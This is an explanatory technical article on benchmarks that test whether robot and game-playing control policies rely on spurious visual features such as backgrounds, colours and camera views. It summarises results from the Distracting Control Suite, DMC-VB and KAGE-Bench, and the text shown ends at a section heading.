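# Benchmarks that test whether control policies rely on spurious features

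## What is a spurious feature, and how can a test environment reveal that a policy relies on one?

A control policy is the rule by which a robot or a game-playing program chooses actions from its observations. The rule is usually a neural network that takes in camera images, sometimes together with joint angles or a written instruction, and outputs motor commands or button presses. A training procedure finds the rule, and it can find one that succeeds for the wrong reason. If a certain background colour accompanies a certain action throughout the training data, a policy can do well by responding to the colour, and the flaw stays hidden until the colour no longer accompanies the right action. Researchers have built test environments, most of them simulated, that deliberately break such correlations.

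Most policies in these environments are trained by reinforcement learning or behaviour cloning. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts by trial and error and receives a numerical reward from the environment, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the total reward. Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning, without a reward, to train the policy to copy the action that a person or an existing controller demonstrated for each observation. The imitation loss measures how much the policy's actions differ from the demonstrated ones. Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take images and an instruction, output actions, and are usually built on a pretrained vision-language model.

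### The cup and the mat

A robot might be trained to lift a red cup from a table that also holds a green one. The cups' positions vary between training episodes, but the red cup always stands on a blue mat and the green cup on bare wood. The red cup's position is the relevant feature, u, because it determines the right action. The mat's position is a spurious feature, v, because it correlates with the right action in training but does not determine it. If the mat is moved away, the robot should still reach for the red cup.

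Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, write down what an ideal policy would satisfy, with a very similar picking task in mind:

P(a | u, v) = P(a | u)

Here a is the action. Given the position of the cup, the position of the mat should make no movement more or less likely. This is a statement of conditional independence. *A Survey on Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Cai and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard definition, which covers only combinations that have a positive probability. In training, the combination of the cup in one place and the mat in another has probability zero. A policy that heads for the blue mat therefore satisfies the equation on every training episode. The condition distinguishes the two policies only if it also covers combinations that training left out, which the test environment must supply.

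### Why the training score cannot choose between the two rules

If the red cup is on the blue mat in every training episode, "lift the red cup" and "lift whatever is on the blue mat" produce the same movements, so they earn the same reward and the same imitation loss. More data of the same kind can't distinguish the two rules, and neither can held-out demonstrations, because they contain the same coincidence. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) found policies that predicted held-out expert actions better than other policies did but performed worse when they were put in control.

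In the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, the on-screen timer happens to track progress through a level. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, not the terrain, and it still reached the training target of 5,000 points. A blind baseline is the score of a policy that lacks the information a task supposedly requires, and here it was as high as the training score.

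The same authors show, for a linear control problem, that when only one training level exists a whole family of policies fits it perfectly. The argument carries over to the cup. Let the robot reach for the point

w × (cup position) + (1 − w) × (mat position).

When the cup and mat are in the same place, the gripper reaches the cup whatever weight w the policy gives to the cup's position relative to the mat's. If the mat is 30 cm from the cup, the gripper goes to the cup when w = 1, to the mat when w = 0, and to the empty table halfway between them when w = 0.5. A policy can therefore rely on a spurious feature only partly, and such a policy may just look clumsy.

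Because these rules score equally well in training, something else must determine which one the policy learns. One factor, according to Tong and colleagues, is how easily a network can extract each feature. Architecture also matters. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several VLAs on the same demonstrations. Some never attempted the task that the misleading cue indicated, while others attempted it almost every time.

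A few exceptions in training can break the tie between values of w. Suppose the mat lies a distance d from the cup in a share q of the episodes. The average squared error of the reaching rule is then q(1 − w)²d², which is zero for every w when q = 0 but has a single minimum, at w = 1, when q is positive. If q is small, however, training favors w = 1 only weakly. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this for reinforcement learning in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. If returns range from 0 to 1 and training can stop at any policy within ε of the best possible return, a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can still be accepted when the share of exceptions is no greater than ε.

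In two of the three simulated maze tasks in their experiments, ordinary training on randomly drawn levels went wrong until about 10% of the levels separated the true goal from its stand-in. In the third, 1% was enough. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports a large improvement in the game CoinRun when 2% of levels separated the two. These results don't establish a percentage that is safe for every task.

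The training examples that break the correlation also need not match the test cases. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a VLA on a real arm with two objects, each filmed from its own camera position. The robot acted on the camera position and ignored the instruction. They then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions. Success in tests that swapped the first two objects' camera positions rose from 0.2 to 0.75, and the robot stopped doing the wrong task, although the training data still showed each of those objects from only one position.

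Spurious correlations can arise partly from the agent's own behaviour, as well as from the environment's setup. *Bad Habits (2023)* describes how a timer, the agent's posture or its last few actions can stand in for the state of the task once its behaviour settles into a routine.

### Distractors and confounds

Test environments use irrelevant features in two ways, which the literature often conflates. One is as a distractor, which varies independently of the right action. In the example, both cups would stand on mats whose colours changed at random between episodes, so that the red cup stood on a blue mat no more often than the green cup did. Mat colour would then carry no information about which cup to lift, and the test would be whether the policy can ignore it. *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) defines visual distractions in this sense, as "variations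 in the input that are irrelevant for the task".

A confound is a feature that correlates with the right action or the reward in training, and the test breaks that correlation. In the original set-up, the blue mat is a confound because it is always under the red cup. Xing and colleagues state the condition formally: shortcuts arise when two features u and v are not independent in the training data, so P(u, v) differs from P(u)P(v). The clearest way to break the correlation is a cue-conflict test, in which the two features indicate different actions. The experimenter puts the green cup on the blue mat and the red cup on bare wood, then watches where the gripper goes. This shows which of two useful cues the policy learned, whereas a distractor test shows how well it ignores a feature that was never useful.

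A common test design changes a feature that was constant during training. This feature resembles a confound but should be classed as a distractor. Suppose the table is blue throughout training and white at the test. Because the table was always blue in training, its color could not indicate which cup to lift. If the robot fails at the test, the more likely explanation is that the scene looks unfamiliar.

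Terminology varies across the literature. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning (2022)* calls inputs that correlate with the training labels "distractor features", which makes them confounds in the sense used here. "Confounder" has a different meaning in work on causal graphs, where Zeng and colleagues define it as an unobserved direct common cause of two observed variables. In the kitchen example, the confounder would be the person's habit of always setting the red cup on the blue mat, and the mat would be only a visible sign of that habit.

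### Sensitivity and cue reliance

Most benchmarks report a generalisation gap, which is performance under training conditions minus performance under changed ones. Conditions are in-distribution if they fall within the range seen in training, and out-of-distribution otherwise. The gap is a crude measure even of generalisation. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning (2021)* points out that a policy that acts at random will probably have a gap of zero.

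When only an irrelevant feature has changed, a gap shows sensitivity, which is any change in behaviour or score, for any reason. Cue reliance is narrower, and measures how much changing the spurious feature alone shifts the policy's actions in the direction that feature indicated in training. Suppose the robot grabs the green cup in 5% of trials when the mat is under the red cup, and in 80% when the mat is under the green cup. Its cue reliance is the difference, 75 percentage points. If the robot had instead frozen or knocked over the red cup in the same trials, its success rate would have fallen just as far, but there would be no evidence that it was following the mat.

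The two come apart in practice. Gerigk and colleagues used a pair of simulated tasks, each filmed from its own viewpoint in training, and then crossed viewpoints and instructions. They counted successes, and separately counted the episodes in which the policy attempted the task that the viewpoint suggested. These are the results for four of their models at the largest difference in viewpoint:

| Model | Success, training pairings | Success, crossed pairings | Attempts at the task the viewpoint suggested |
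|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 37% | 4% | 45% |
| MiniVLA | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% |

On the crossed pairings, MiniVLA attempted the wrong task every time and SmolVLA never did, a difference that their success rates alone don't show. SmolVLA's zero doesn't rule out some influence from the viewpoint, because an episode counts as a wrong-task attempt only if the gripper is nearer the wrong object when it first closes. The count would miss a policy that the viewpoint pulled only part of the way, like the robot with w just above one half.

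Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a similar swap in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*. Their baseline policy never completed the commanded task and scored 0.73 on a measure of how often it did the other task instead, so an unfamiliar camera angle cannot fully explain its failure. Langosco and colleagues make a similar distinction in reinforcement learning between an agent that dies or gets stuck and one that plays skilfully towards the wrong goal.

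Physical robots show the same mixture. In another experiment by Gerigk and colleagues, a two-armed robot had to put a cup on the left or right target as instructed. In training, the purple cup always went left and the green cup right. When the test instructions reversed this pairing, SmolVLA-V1 succeeded in 57.5% of trials, followed the colour in 17.5%, and failed in some other way in the remaining 25%. When the purple-cup demonstrations also had a blue towel in the background, and the test reversed the pairings for both colour and towel, the model followed these cues in every trial.

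A policy can rely on a spurious feature even if that feature is imperfectly correlated with the correct action. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies (2026)* describes a robot that takes a book from a shelf using one of two motions. In the demonstrations, each motion appeared more often with one background colour. When tested against the white background, which usually went with a horizontal pull, the robot often pulled horizontally even when another book lay on top and fell. It succeeded only 44% of the time, but rebalancing the demonstrations raised this to 84%. Because the background stayed white throughout the test while the other books moved, the low score alone would not have shown that the policy relied on colour. The evidence is that the robot wrongly used the motion associated with white, and that rebalancing the demonstrations improved its success rate. Repeating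 the same arrangements of books against the other background would have been a more direct test.

### Interventions, and why simulators make them cheap

That missing comparison is an intervention, written do(v) in causal theory, which sets one variable to a chosen value and leaves the rest alone. De Haan and colleagues explain that an intervention removes the influence of whatever normally determines the variable. For example, an experimenter can put the mat under the green cup, even though it was always put under the red one before. The training data can't provide this comparison because it contains no episode with the mat under the green cup.

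Changing only one feature of a real kitchen is hard. Moving the mat may also alter a reflection or the height of the cup by a few millimetres, and somebody has to reset the table after every attempt. Gerigk and colleagues ran twenty trials per configuration on their physical robot, with one trained policy per condition. A simulator can change the mat's colour and leave everything else the same. In *CausalWorld* (Ahmed, Träuble and colleagues, 2020), a simulated robot arranges blocks, and the user can set floor colour, block size, mass and many other variables directly. Each variable has two non-overlapping sets of values, A and B. A policy can train with every variable in A and then be tested with a single variable from B.

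A fast simulator also helps. *KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky et al., 2026) changes the appearance of a simple platform game while keeping its physics and rewards fixed. Its simulator runs at up to 33 million steps per second on one graphics processor. Training a policy on it is far slower, at about 52,000 steps per second, but still fast enough to test many visual changes one at a time.

An intervention that changes only the mat shows that the mat caused any resulting change in behaviour. A record of where the gripper went is still needed to tell whether the policy relies on the mat as a cue.

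### Three families of environment

Distracting-control suites add irrelevant variation to standard simulated control tasks, such as swinging up a pole or making a two-legged figure walk. Stone and colleagues vary backgrounds, object colours and camera position without changing the physics. These suites mostly test whether a policy can filter out the irrelevant variation.

Procedurally generated games build each level from a random seed, so experimenters can train agents on some levels and test them on others. In Procgen, a widely used collection of these games, agents usually train on 200 levels and are tested on the full range. Because the same generator produces both sets, a coincidence that holds in every training level can also hold in every test level. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning (2018)* introduced CoinRun, a game that always places its coin at the far right.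 Researchers had to modify the game to find out what agents had learned from the coin's fixed position.

In manipulation suites, simulated arms push, lift and stack objects. These suites can support either test design because the object, viewpoint, background and instruction are separate settings. They are also the closest to physical robots. For example, the robot in CausalWorld copies an open-source robot that a laboratory can build.

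## How much do policies lose when backgrounds, colours and camera views vary?

In 2021 tests on a standard set of simulated control tasks, the most successful of six methods lost about 60% of its score when the background, colours and camera view all changed slightly at once. A method published in November 2026 scores twice as high on one version of the same test. The loss depends heavily on whether the policy trained with the variation, how many features vary at once, and how much reward a policy can earn without useful visual information.

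### From video backgrounds to a common test

Most of this work builds on the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies that a policy must balance, swing or drive forward. Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1 and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the maximum return is 1,000. The camera, lighting and background never change. Stone and colleagues point out that every change in the image is therefore relevant to the task, so a policy never has to ignore anything.

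Zhang, Wu and Pineau (2018), in *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the black pixels of Atari games with real footage of driving cars, keeping the frames in order so that the background moved smoothly. They trained four common algorithms on 16 games. In Amidar, two of the algorithms did almost as well with random noise in the background as with plain black, but much worse with video. Training and testing used the same 840 videos, so the experiment measured how hard it is to learn with a distracting background and did not test the policies on new backgrounds.

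Zhang and colleagues also put video under simulated running and swimming robots, and returns hardly fell. To find out why, they replaced the whole image with random noise, and two algorithms still learned policies as good as before. These policies were open-loop, meaning that their movements did not depend on the observation, and the robot tasks were left out of the proposed benchmark. A small loss under distraction is evidence that a policy filters out the distraction only if a policy that cannot see the image does much worse.

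Later suites extended this design. The Distracting Control Suite added camera and colour changes and made the strength of each distraction adjustable. At about the same time, *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (Hansen and Wang, 2020) introduced the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, in which every policy is trained in one unchanging scene and then tested on colours and videos absent from training. *DMC-VB* (Ortiz, Dedieu and colleagues, 2024) added recorded demonstrations for behaviour cloning, with the simulator's true state stored alongside each image.

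### How the Distracting Control Suite works

The suite has six tasks: catching a ball in a cup, swinging up a pole on a cart, making a two-legged "cheetah" run, spinning an object with a finger, reaching a target with a two-joint arm, and making a walker walk. The software alters the scene just before the simulator draws each image, so the physics and rewards stay the same.

A number β between 0 and 1 sets the strength of the camera and colour distractions. For the camera, the largest change in each viewing angle is 90° × β, and the distance ranges from (1 − 0.5β) to (1 + 1.5β) times the original. For colour, β is the largest shift in each of the red, green and blue channels, on a scale from 0 to 1. The background's difficulty is the number of different videos, up to 60, from a public collection called DAVIS. The two standard levels combine all three distractions:

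| Distraction | Easy | Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Camera angles | up to 9° | up to 18° |
| Camera distance | 0.95 to 1.15 times the original | 0.9 to 1.3 times the original |
| Colour shift per channel | up to 0.1 | up to 0.2 |
| Background videos | 4 | 8 |

Each level has a static and a dynamic setting. In the static setting, the software picks a camera position, a set of colours and a single video frame at the start of each episode and keeps them fixed. In the dynamic setting, the camera drifts, the colours shift gradually and the video plays. After its last frame, the video runs backwards so that the background never jumps.

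### Distractions only at the test

Stone and colleagues first trained policies on the ordinary tasks and added one distraction at a time at the test. The best methods lost half their score at these points:

- for colour, at β = 0.6, a very visible change;
- for the camera, at β = 0.2, which allows a tilt or turn of up to 18°;
- for the background, when the video made up less than 10% of a blend with the original backdrop.

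Whether the distraction moved during the episode made little difference. *Measuring Visual Generalization in Continuous Control from Pixels* (2020) reports a similar pattern on another extended set of control tasks, where policies adapted to subtle changes in camera position and lighting but struggled with changes in texture and scenery.

The three half-score points can't show that colour matters less than viewpoint in general, because a β of 0.2 for an angle isn't comparable to a β of 0.2 for a shade of red. A new background also changes most of the pixels in the image, while recolouring a thin pole changes few. Because the background never varied in training, the drop in score reflects sensitivity to an unfamiliar image rather than reliance on a cue.

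### Distractions in training as well

The second experiment also included the distractions in training. This helped substantially with backgrounds and somewhat with camera changes, but hardly at all with colour. Adding more training videos lowered the score on those videos but raised it on unseen ones, though this benefit eventually levelled off. Moving distractions now gave better results than static ones, possibly because the policy saw a new variation in every frame instead of one per episode.

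The benchmark proper applies all three distractions together. Stone and colleagues compared two algorithms. Soft actor-critic (SAC) trains a policy network alongside a network that estimates future reward, while QT-Opt trains only the second kind and searches for the action with the highest estimate. They ran each algorithm plain and with two forms of random image cropping, RAD and DrQ. These are the mean returns over the six tasks after 500,000 steps:

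| Method | No distractions | Easy, static | Easy, dynamic | Medium, static | Medium, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 265 | 94 | 98 | 76 | 86 |
| SAC+RAD | 836 | 182 | 270 | 113 | 89 |
| SAC+DrQ | 808 | 166 | 199 | 126 | 89 |
| QT-Opt | 372 | 149 | 118 | 109 | 87 |
| QT-Opt+RAD | 820 | 317 | 343 | 165 | 103 |
| QT-Opt+DrQ | 801 | 299 | 265 | 170 | 102 |

SAC+RAD kept 22% of its score at the easy static level and 14% at the medium one. Distractions also changed the ranking. SAC+RAD and QT-Opt+RAD were statistically indistinguishable without them, but at the easy static level QT-Opt+RAD scored 317 and SAC+RAD scored 182.

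The averages don't show how widely results differ between tasks. At the easy level, QT-Opt+RAD scored 711 on finger spinning with static distractions and 393 with dynamic ones. On the reaching task, it scored higher with dynamic distractions (428) than with static ones (181). It is therefore hard to say whether dynamic distractions are generally worse.

Stone and colleagues measured how much reward a policy could earn without useful visual input by turning the camera backwards, so that the image showed nothing relevant to the task, and keeping the other medium-level settings. In the medium dynamic setting, the ordinary policies barely beat this blind baseline. In the table, plain SAC, which had scarcely learned the clean tasks, trailed SAC+RAD by 571 points without distractions but by only 3 at the medium dynamic level. When scores are this close to the baseline, we can't use them to distinguish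 a method that filters out a few distractions from one that filters out none.

### Combined distractions cost more than their separate effects suggest

If each distraction removed a fixed share of the score regardless of the others, the shares that remain could be multiplied. For QT-Opt+DrQ on easy static, the policy kept 0.91 of its undistracted score with camera changes alone, 0.95 with colour changes alone and 0.59 with new backgrounds alone:

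0.91 × 0.95 × 0.59 ≈ 0.51

The measured share was 0.37 when all three varied. The product predicted a return of about 410 points, but the policy earned 299. The gap was larger at the medium dynamic level, where the predicted share was 0.38 and the measured share was 0.13. The product was too high in all 16 combinations of method, level and setting.

"No interaction" can also be defined by adding the separate losses instead of multiplying. For QT-Opt+DrQ on easy static, the losses are 9%, 5% and 41%, which would leave 45%, still more than the measured 37%. The evidence that distractions compound is weaker for SAC+RAD in the same setting, where the product was 0.24 against a measured 0.22 and the separate losses add up to more than 100%.

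Stone and colleagues do not establish a mechanism. One plausible explanation is that a policy has several ways to find the body it controls. It can rely on the body's colour when only the background varies and on the plain backdrop when only the colour varies, but on neither when both vary. Testing this would require scores for pairs of distractions, but the published comparison covers only five of the eight possible combinations of the three distractions: none, each one alone, and all three.

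Benchmarks like KAGE-Bench, which change visual factors separately, can identify a factor that does harm by itself. But a policy that seems nearly unaffected by camera and colour changes in separate tests can still lose much more performance than expected when these changes are combined with a new background. Predicting performance in a scene where everything varies therefore requires at least some combined tests, and even those may not carry over to physical robots.

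### Training in one scene and testing in others

In the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, every policy trains in the same clean scene, whereas Stone and colleagues left the training conditions adjustable. Two of the benchmark's four tests randomise the colours of the background, floor and body, mildly or strongly. The other two replace only the sky ("easy") or the entire background, including the floor ("hard"), with video.

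On the walking task, a SAC policy with random cropping scored 606 on the easy video test and 56 on the hard one. Hansen and Wang suggest that such policies tend to rely on features like shadows, which may correlate with the reward in training but can disappear at the test. A walker's shadow moves with its body and so carries information about posture, which makes it a confound rather than a distractor. However, the drop in score does not isolate the effect of losing the shadow, because the hard test also removes the visible floor and fills much more of the image with moving pictures. Removing only the shadows from the clean scene would directly test whether the policy relies on them.

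Their own method, SODA, blends each training image half and half with an unrelated photograph. It trains the vision part of the network to produce the same features for the blended image as for the original, while the part that chooses actions learns only from the originals. On the walking task, SODA scored 768 on the easy video test and 381 on the hard one.

Another test used a simulated arm that pushes a cube onto a disc. The arm scores 1 point for each of 50 steps that the cube spends on the disc, minus a small penalty for distance. Plain SAC scored 14.5 in the training scene and 0.9 with a video background. A version trained with randomised colours scored 9.3 in the training scene and 7.0 with video, while SODA scored 21.3 and 13.9. Colour randomisation had the smallest generalisation gap, at 2.3 points, but SODA scored about twice as high with the video background.

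### What paired images and states make measurable

A policy may score low on distracting images because it failed to extract the body's position and motion from them, or because the task was too hard to learn even with perfect perception. To separate these explanations, Ortiz and colleagues record the simulator's state, such as joint angles and velocities, with every image. They train one policy by behaviour cloning on the states and others on the images. The states contain no distractions, so the state policy's score approximates what a policy with perfect perception could achieve from the same demonstrations.

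For demonstrations from expert controllers, the mean returns were:

| Task | States | Clean images | Static distractions | Dynamic distractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 960 | 948 | 932 | 913 |
| Cheetah | 890 | 861 | 493 | 329 |
| Humanoid | 780 | 587 | 103 | 82 |

Training varied the background, camera and body colour, and the test used new examples of the same kinds of distraction. The cheetah scored only 29 points lower when it learned from clean images instead of states, but dynamic distractions lowered its score by another 532. The humanoid had already lost 193 points on clean images, so part of its difficulty is unrelated to distraction. The walker lost almost no points, so a benchmark with only that task would have made the problem look nearly solved.

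Demonstrations from a weaker controller can also help a policy cope with distractions. The cheetah policy that copied a mediocre controller scored 460 on clean images and 417 with dynamic distractions, while the one that copied an expert scored 329 with dynamic distractions. Ortiz and colleagues expect this is because the mediocre controller visited a wider range of situations. A policy that misreads an image and makes a mistake is then more likely to end up in a situation the demonstrations covered. So even when only the visuals change, the drop in score may partly measure how well the policy recovers from mistakes.

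Ortiz and colleagues also used the paired data to inspect what information the vision networks keep. They froze each trained network and trained two decoders on its output, one to rebuild the image and one to recover the state. With distractions present, the network trained by plain behaviour cloning gave poor image reconstructions but good state estimates. It had largely discarded the background and body colour while keeping the posture. An autoencoder, which is trained to reproduce its input, preserved the image best but lost much of the state, and policies built on it did badly. Decoding gives more direct evidence of filtering than a policy's return does, but it shows only what information is present, not whether the policy acts on it.

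In another part of the dataset, a four-legged "ant" walks through mazes towards a green sphere that the images do not show, so the image alone does not determine the right direction. These tasks measure whether a vision network that learned from apparently aimless exploration can help with a new goal. Ortiz and colleagues pretrained networks on a million steps of walks between random points, then gave each policy ten demonstrations of one fixed route. Pretraining improved the results here, but none of the pretraining methods improved on plain behaviour cloning in the ordinary tasks when the full set of expert demonstrations was available.

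### Why these suites measure filtering

Ortiz and colleagues also write down the assumption that underlies this kind of benchmark. They divide the state into a part s₁ that the agent can control or that matters to the reward, such as joint positions and the goal, and a part s₂ that contains the background, camera view and body colour. The two parts evolve separately:

T(s′ | s, a) = T₁(s₁′ | s₁, a) × T₂(s₂′ | s₂)

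Here T gives the probability of the next state s′ after action a in state s. The action affects only s₁, and the best action depends only on s₁.

Even when the equation holds, the background can carry information about the task. If episodes with the target on the left always began with a beach video and those with the target on the right with a street video, the background and the task state could still evolve separately, but a policy could infer the target's position from the video. The suites avoid this by drawing distractions at random, independently of the task state, so the distractions carry no information about the right action, apart from side effects such as the missing shadows.

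The scores therefore measure how well a policy ignores random videos, not which of several correlated cues it relies on. A policy that ignores random videos perfectly could still learn to follow the beach and the street if they reliably marked the target.

A policy also can't simply filter out camera changes, as it can a background video, because the viewpoint determines how the body appears. When the camera rolls by 18°, an upright walker looks as though it is falling, so the policy has to account for the camera angle to read the posture correctly.

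### Where methods stand in late 2026

*Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean return of 701 on the easy dynamic level, with all three distractions active and four background videos held out for the test. On that level, the best method that Stone and colleagues tested scored 343, and CoRe, another method from 2021, scored 586. The 701 is not far below the 820 to 836 that the leading methods in the original comparison reached without distractions after the same number of steps. Freed and colleagues tested only the easy level, so their result does not show by how much the method would outperform the blind baseline on the medium level.

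Freed and colleagues' method, VIBES, uses model-based reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns a compact internal state and a model that predicts how it will change. Dreamer, a widely used family of such methods, learns its internal state partly by reconstructing the image, which encourages it to store the background in detail. VIBES omits reconstruction and instead requires the internal state to predict the reward, and to predict the next internal state as well as the full history of images could. It also limits how much the internal state can hold, so information that these predictions don't need is discarded. When Freed and colleagues added image reconstruction to the same architecture, the mean score fell from 701 to 417. DreamerV3, a recent version of Dreamer, scored 277.

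VIBES did not beat earlier methods on every task. It scored 930 on reaching, where the best earlier method in the comparison scored 598, but 574 on walking, where an older method scored 744. Freed and colleagues suggest that many methods concentrate on whatever the agent's actions influence. The target in the reaching task does not respond to actions, so such methods may discard it along with the background, even though the task depends on it.

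Methods that train policies in clean scenes have also improved. In *VIGOR*, Park, Myung and colleagues (2026) tested nine methods on six control tasks with seven kinds of unseen visual distraction. Their method scored 777.6 on average, against 752.0 for the runner-up and 599.1 for TD-MPC2, the model-based method it builds on. Dr. G, a 2025 method designed for the same problem, averaged 623.7. Park and colleagues argue that model-based methods are especially vulnerable because they plan several steps ahead, so when an unfamiliar image produces a wrong internal state, each further prediction starts from that error.

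VIGOR addresses this by distorting half of the images in each training batch and requiring the model's predictions to match those for nearly undistorted images. Its standard distortion blends in other pictures, as SODA's does, so the policy trains in a clean scene but sees images that resemble a changed background. The method still performed well with two quite different distortions, so that resemblance doesn't explain the whole gain. It still has difficulty with unseen camera rotations, which is consistent with the idea that a policy can ignore a background but must account for a viewpoint.

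Scores from different papers are often not comparable, even when the benchmark has the same name. *TaskSense* (2026) describes the Distracting Control Suite as the standard tasks with moving natural backgrounds. If the camera and colours stay fixed, that is a much easier test than the one on which VIBES scored 701. *StarWM* (2026) uses moving backgrounds with the video frames either in order or replaced by a random frame at every step. The random version keeps the visual clutter but removes the smooth motion, so comparing the two can show which one hurts performance. Smooth motion is a particular risk for methods that learn by finding what is predictable over time, because ordinary video is predictable too.

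A network that filters out more of the background does not always score higher. Freed and colleagues also trained policies to lift a cube in front of 88 photorealistic indoor scenes. For each image, they found the five others that the network represented most similarly. With DreamerV3, 41% of these showed the same room as the original image, compared with 8% for VIBES and about 1% expected by chance. DreamerV3 had clearly kept a lot of information about the room, yet its return was 607 against 562 for VIBES, a difference within the statistical noise. DreamerV3 had about three times as many parameters, so it perhaps had enough capacity to store both the room and the cube. Training and testing used the same 88 scenes, so the experiment does not show how either policy would perform with a room it had never seen.

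## Can a loss of performance be traced to a single visual factor?

A loss of performance can be traced to a single visual factor if the test changes only how the scene looks, and changes one aspect of its appearance at a time. Cherepanov and colleagues designed KAGE-Bench (ICML 2026) to meet both conditions, so its results identify which change in appearance caused a loss. As with the new backgrounds in the Distracting Control Suite, a loss is evidence that the policy is sensitive to the change, but not that it relies on a cue.

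### The game and its 34 pairs

The benchmark runs on KAGE-Env, a side-scrolling platform game in which a character runs to the right over uneven ground. At each step the policy receives one colour image of 128 × 128 pixels and can press left, right and jump in any combination, which gives eight actions. Every episode lasts 500 steps. A perfect run covers about 500 pixels, and an episode counts as a success if the character covers at least 490.

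With the default settings, the reward at each step is

r = 0.2 × (new ground covered) − 10 × [jump pressed] − 5 × [no horizontal movement] − 0.1

Each square bracket equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise. A perfect run earns only about 100 points for distance, and ten presses of the jump button cancel that. The best policies end with a return of about −10, which corresponds to roughly six jumps.

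The game has 93 adjustable parameters, and the benchmark changes only those that affect rendering. It has 34 pairs of configurations, each with one for training and one for testing, divided into six groups. The filters group changes the whole image, for example its hue or brightness. The effects group adds point lights, and the layout group recolours the platforms. The other three change the background, add moving figures that don't interact with the character, or alter the character's appearance.

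Cherepanov and colleagues describe each pair as differing in exactly one parameter, but at least one pair changes both shape and colour, from a teal circle to a pink line.

### Why a visual gap is a gap between two policies

Let s be the state of the game, such as the character's position and the terrain, and let o be the image. Under visual settings ξ, the renderer produces image o from state s with probability O_ξ(o | s). The policy π then chooses action a with probability π(a | o). Averaging over the images gives the probability of each action in each state:

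π_ξ(a | s) = Σ_o π(a | o) × O_ξ(o | s)

Cherepanov and colleagues call π_ξ the induced state policy. Suppose the character stands in front of a step and has to jump. Against the training background, the policy presses jump with probability 0.9. A noisy background produces two equally likely images, and the policy presses jump with probability 0.1 on one and 0.5 on the other. Its induced probability of jumping in that state is then 0.3, the average of the two.

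The next state depends only on the current state and the action, so an image can affect the future only through the action. Now compare two games with the same starting states. In one, π acts on images. In the other, π_ξ acts directly on states. The first actions have the same distribution in both games, so the second states do too, and so on to the end of the episode. Return, distance and success depend only on states and actions, so they also have the same distributions. Writing J for the expected return, we get for any two visual settings ξ and ξ′:

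J(π under ξ) − J(π under ξ′) = J(π_ξ) − J(π_ξ′)

The left side shows one policy playing under two renderings, and the right side shows two state policies playing the same game. The loss of performance therefore can't come from harder physics or a different reward.

The proof assumes that the renderer samples each image independently, given the state, but KAGE-Env normally picks one background for a whole episode. A policy that plays perfectly on black and never jumps on white would succeed half the time if half the test episodes used each background. The averaged policy would jump with probability one half whenever a jump was due, so in a run that needed six well-timed jumps, it would have a 1 in 64 chance of making them all. The equation holds if we count the background as part of the state, or apply it to each background separately and then average the returns. The loss is still due to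 the rendering, because neither background changes the game.

Cherepanov and colleagues trained on a black background, then tested on a mix of black and white backgrounds, then black, white and red, and so on up to five colours. Success fell with each added colour. With five colours, the familiar black background appears in only a fifth of the episodes, so the mixing alone would lower success even if every new colour were equally hard.

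The theorem also doesn't show that a better policy could have avoided the loss. One filter multiplies each pixel's difference from mid-grey by 128, which drives nearly every colour channel to its minimum or maximum. Another test adds seven shapes identical to the character. Both changes may remove information that even an ideal policy would need. Training a policy under the changed rendering would show how much of the loss is avoidable.

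### Which changes did the most damage

The main baseline is a convolutional network trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. Cherepanov and colleagues trained it ten times for each pair, for 25 million steps each time. The losses in the table are relative to the score under the training view:

| Group | Pairs | Success, training view | Success, test view | Loss of success | Loss of distance |
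|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | 9 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 86.8% | 11.7% |
| Effects | 3 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 80.5% | 20.8% |
| Layout | 1 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 62.8% | 4.0% |
| Background | 10 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 53.3% | 30.5% |
| Distractors | 6 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 30.9% | 4.0% |
| Agent appearance | 5 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 21.1% | 2.4% |

The 53.3% loss for backgrounds is an average over ten pairs of training and test backgrounds, and no single pair came close to it. In five pairs, policies trained on plain black lost between 92% and 99% of their success, and switching from black to random noise reduced success by 98.9%. In the other five, policies trained on several colours or on pictures lost at most 18.8%. Policies trained with three pictures and tested with a different one did about 1% better than in training, which is effectively no change.

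Training with even a single background picture kept the loss of performance below 10%. Variety between episodes can't explain this, because one picture, like a black screen, is the same in every episode. Perhaps the picture helps because it scrolls as the character runs, so the policy has to find the ground and the obstacles against a changing backdrop.

The effects within the distractor group vary just as much. Extra characters at fixed places in the world reduced performance by 1.4% or less. Characters that followed the camera reduced it by 14% when they had assorted designs and by 31% when they looked like the player's own character. The seven identical shapes reduced it by 92%.

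The pink line allows a small check on how changes combine. The loss was 30.0% when only the shape changed, 14.1% when only the colour changed, and 31.3% when both changed. If the separate effects multiplied, the combined loss would be about 40%. The results show no sign of the compounding seen in the Distracting Control Suite, although ten runs per pair are too few to rule it out.

### How distance can hold up while success collapses

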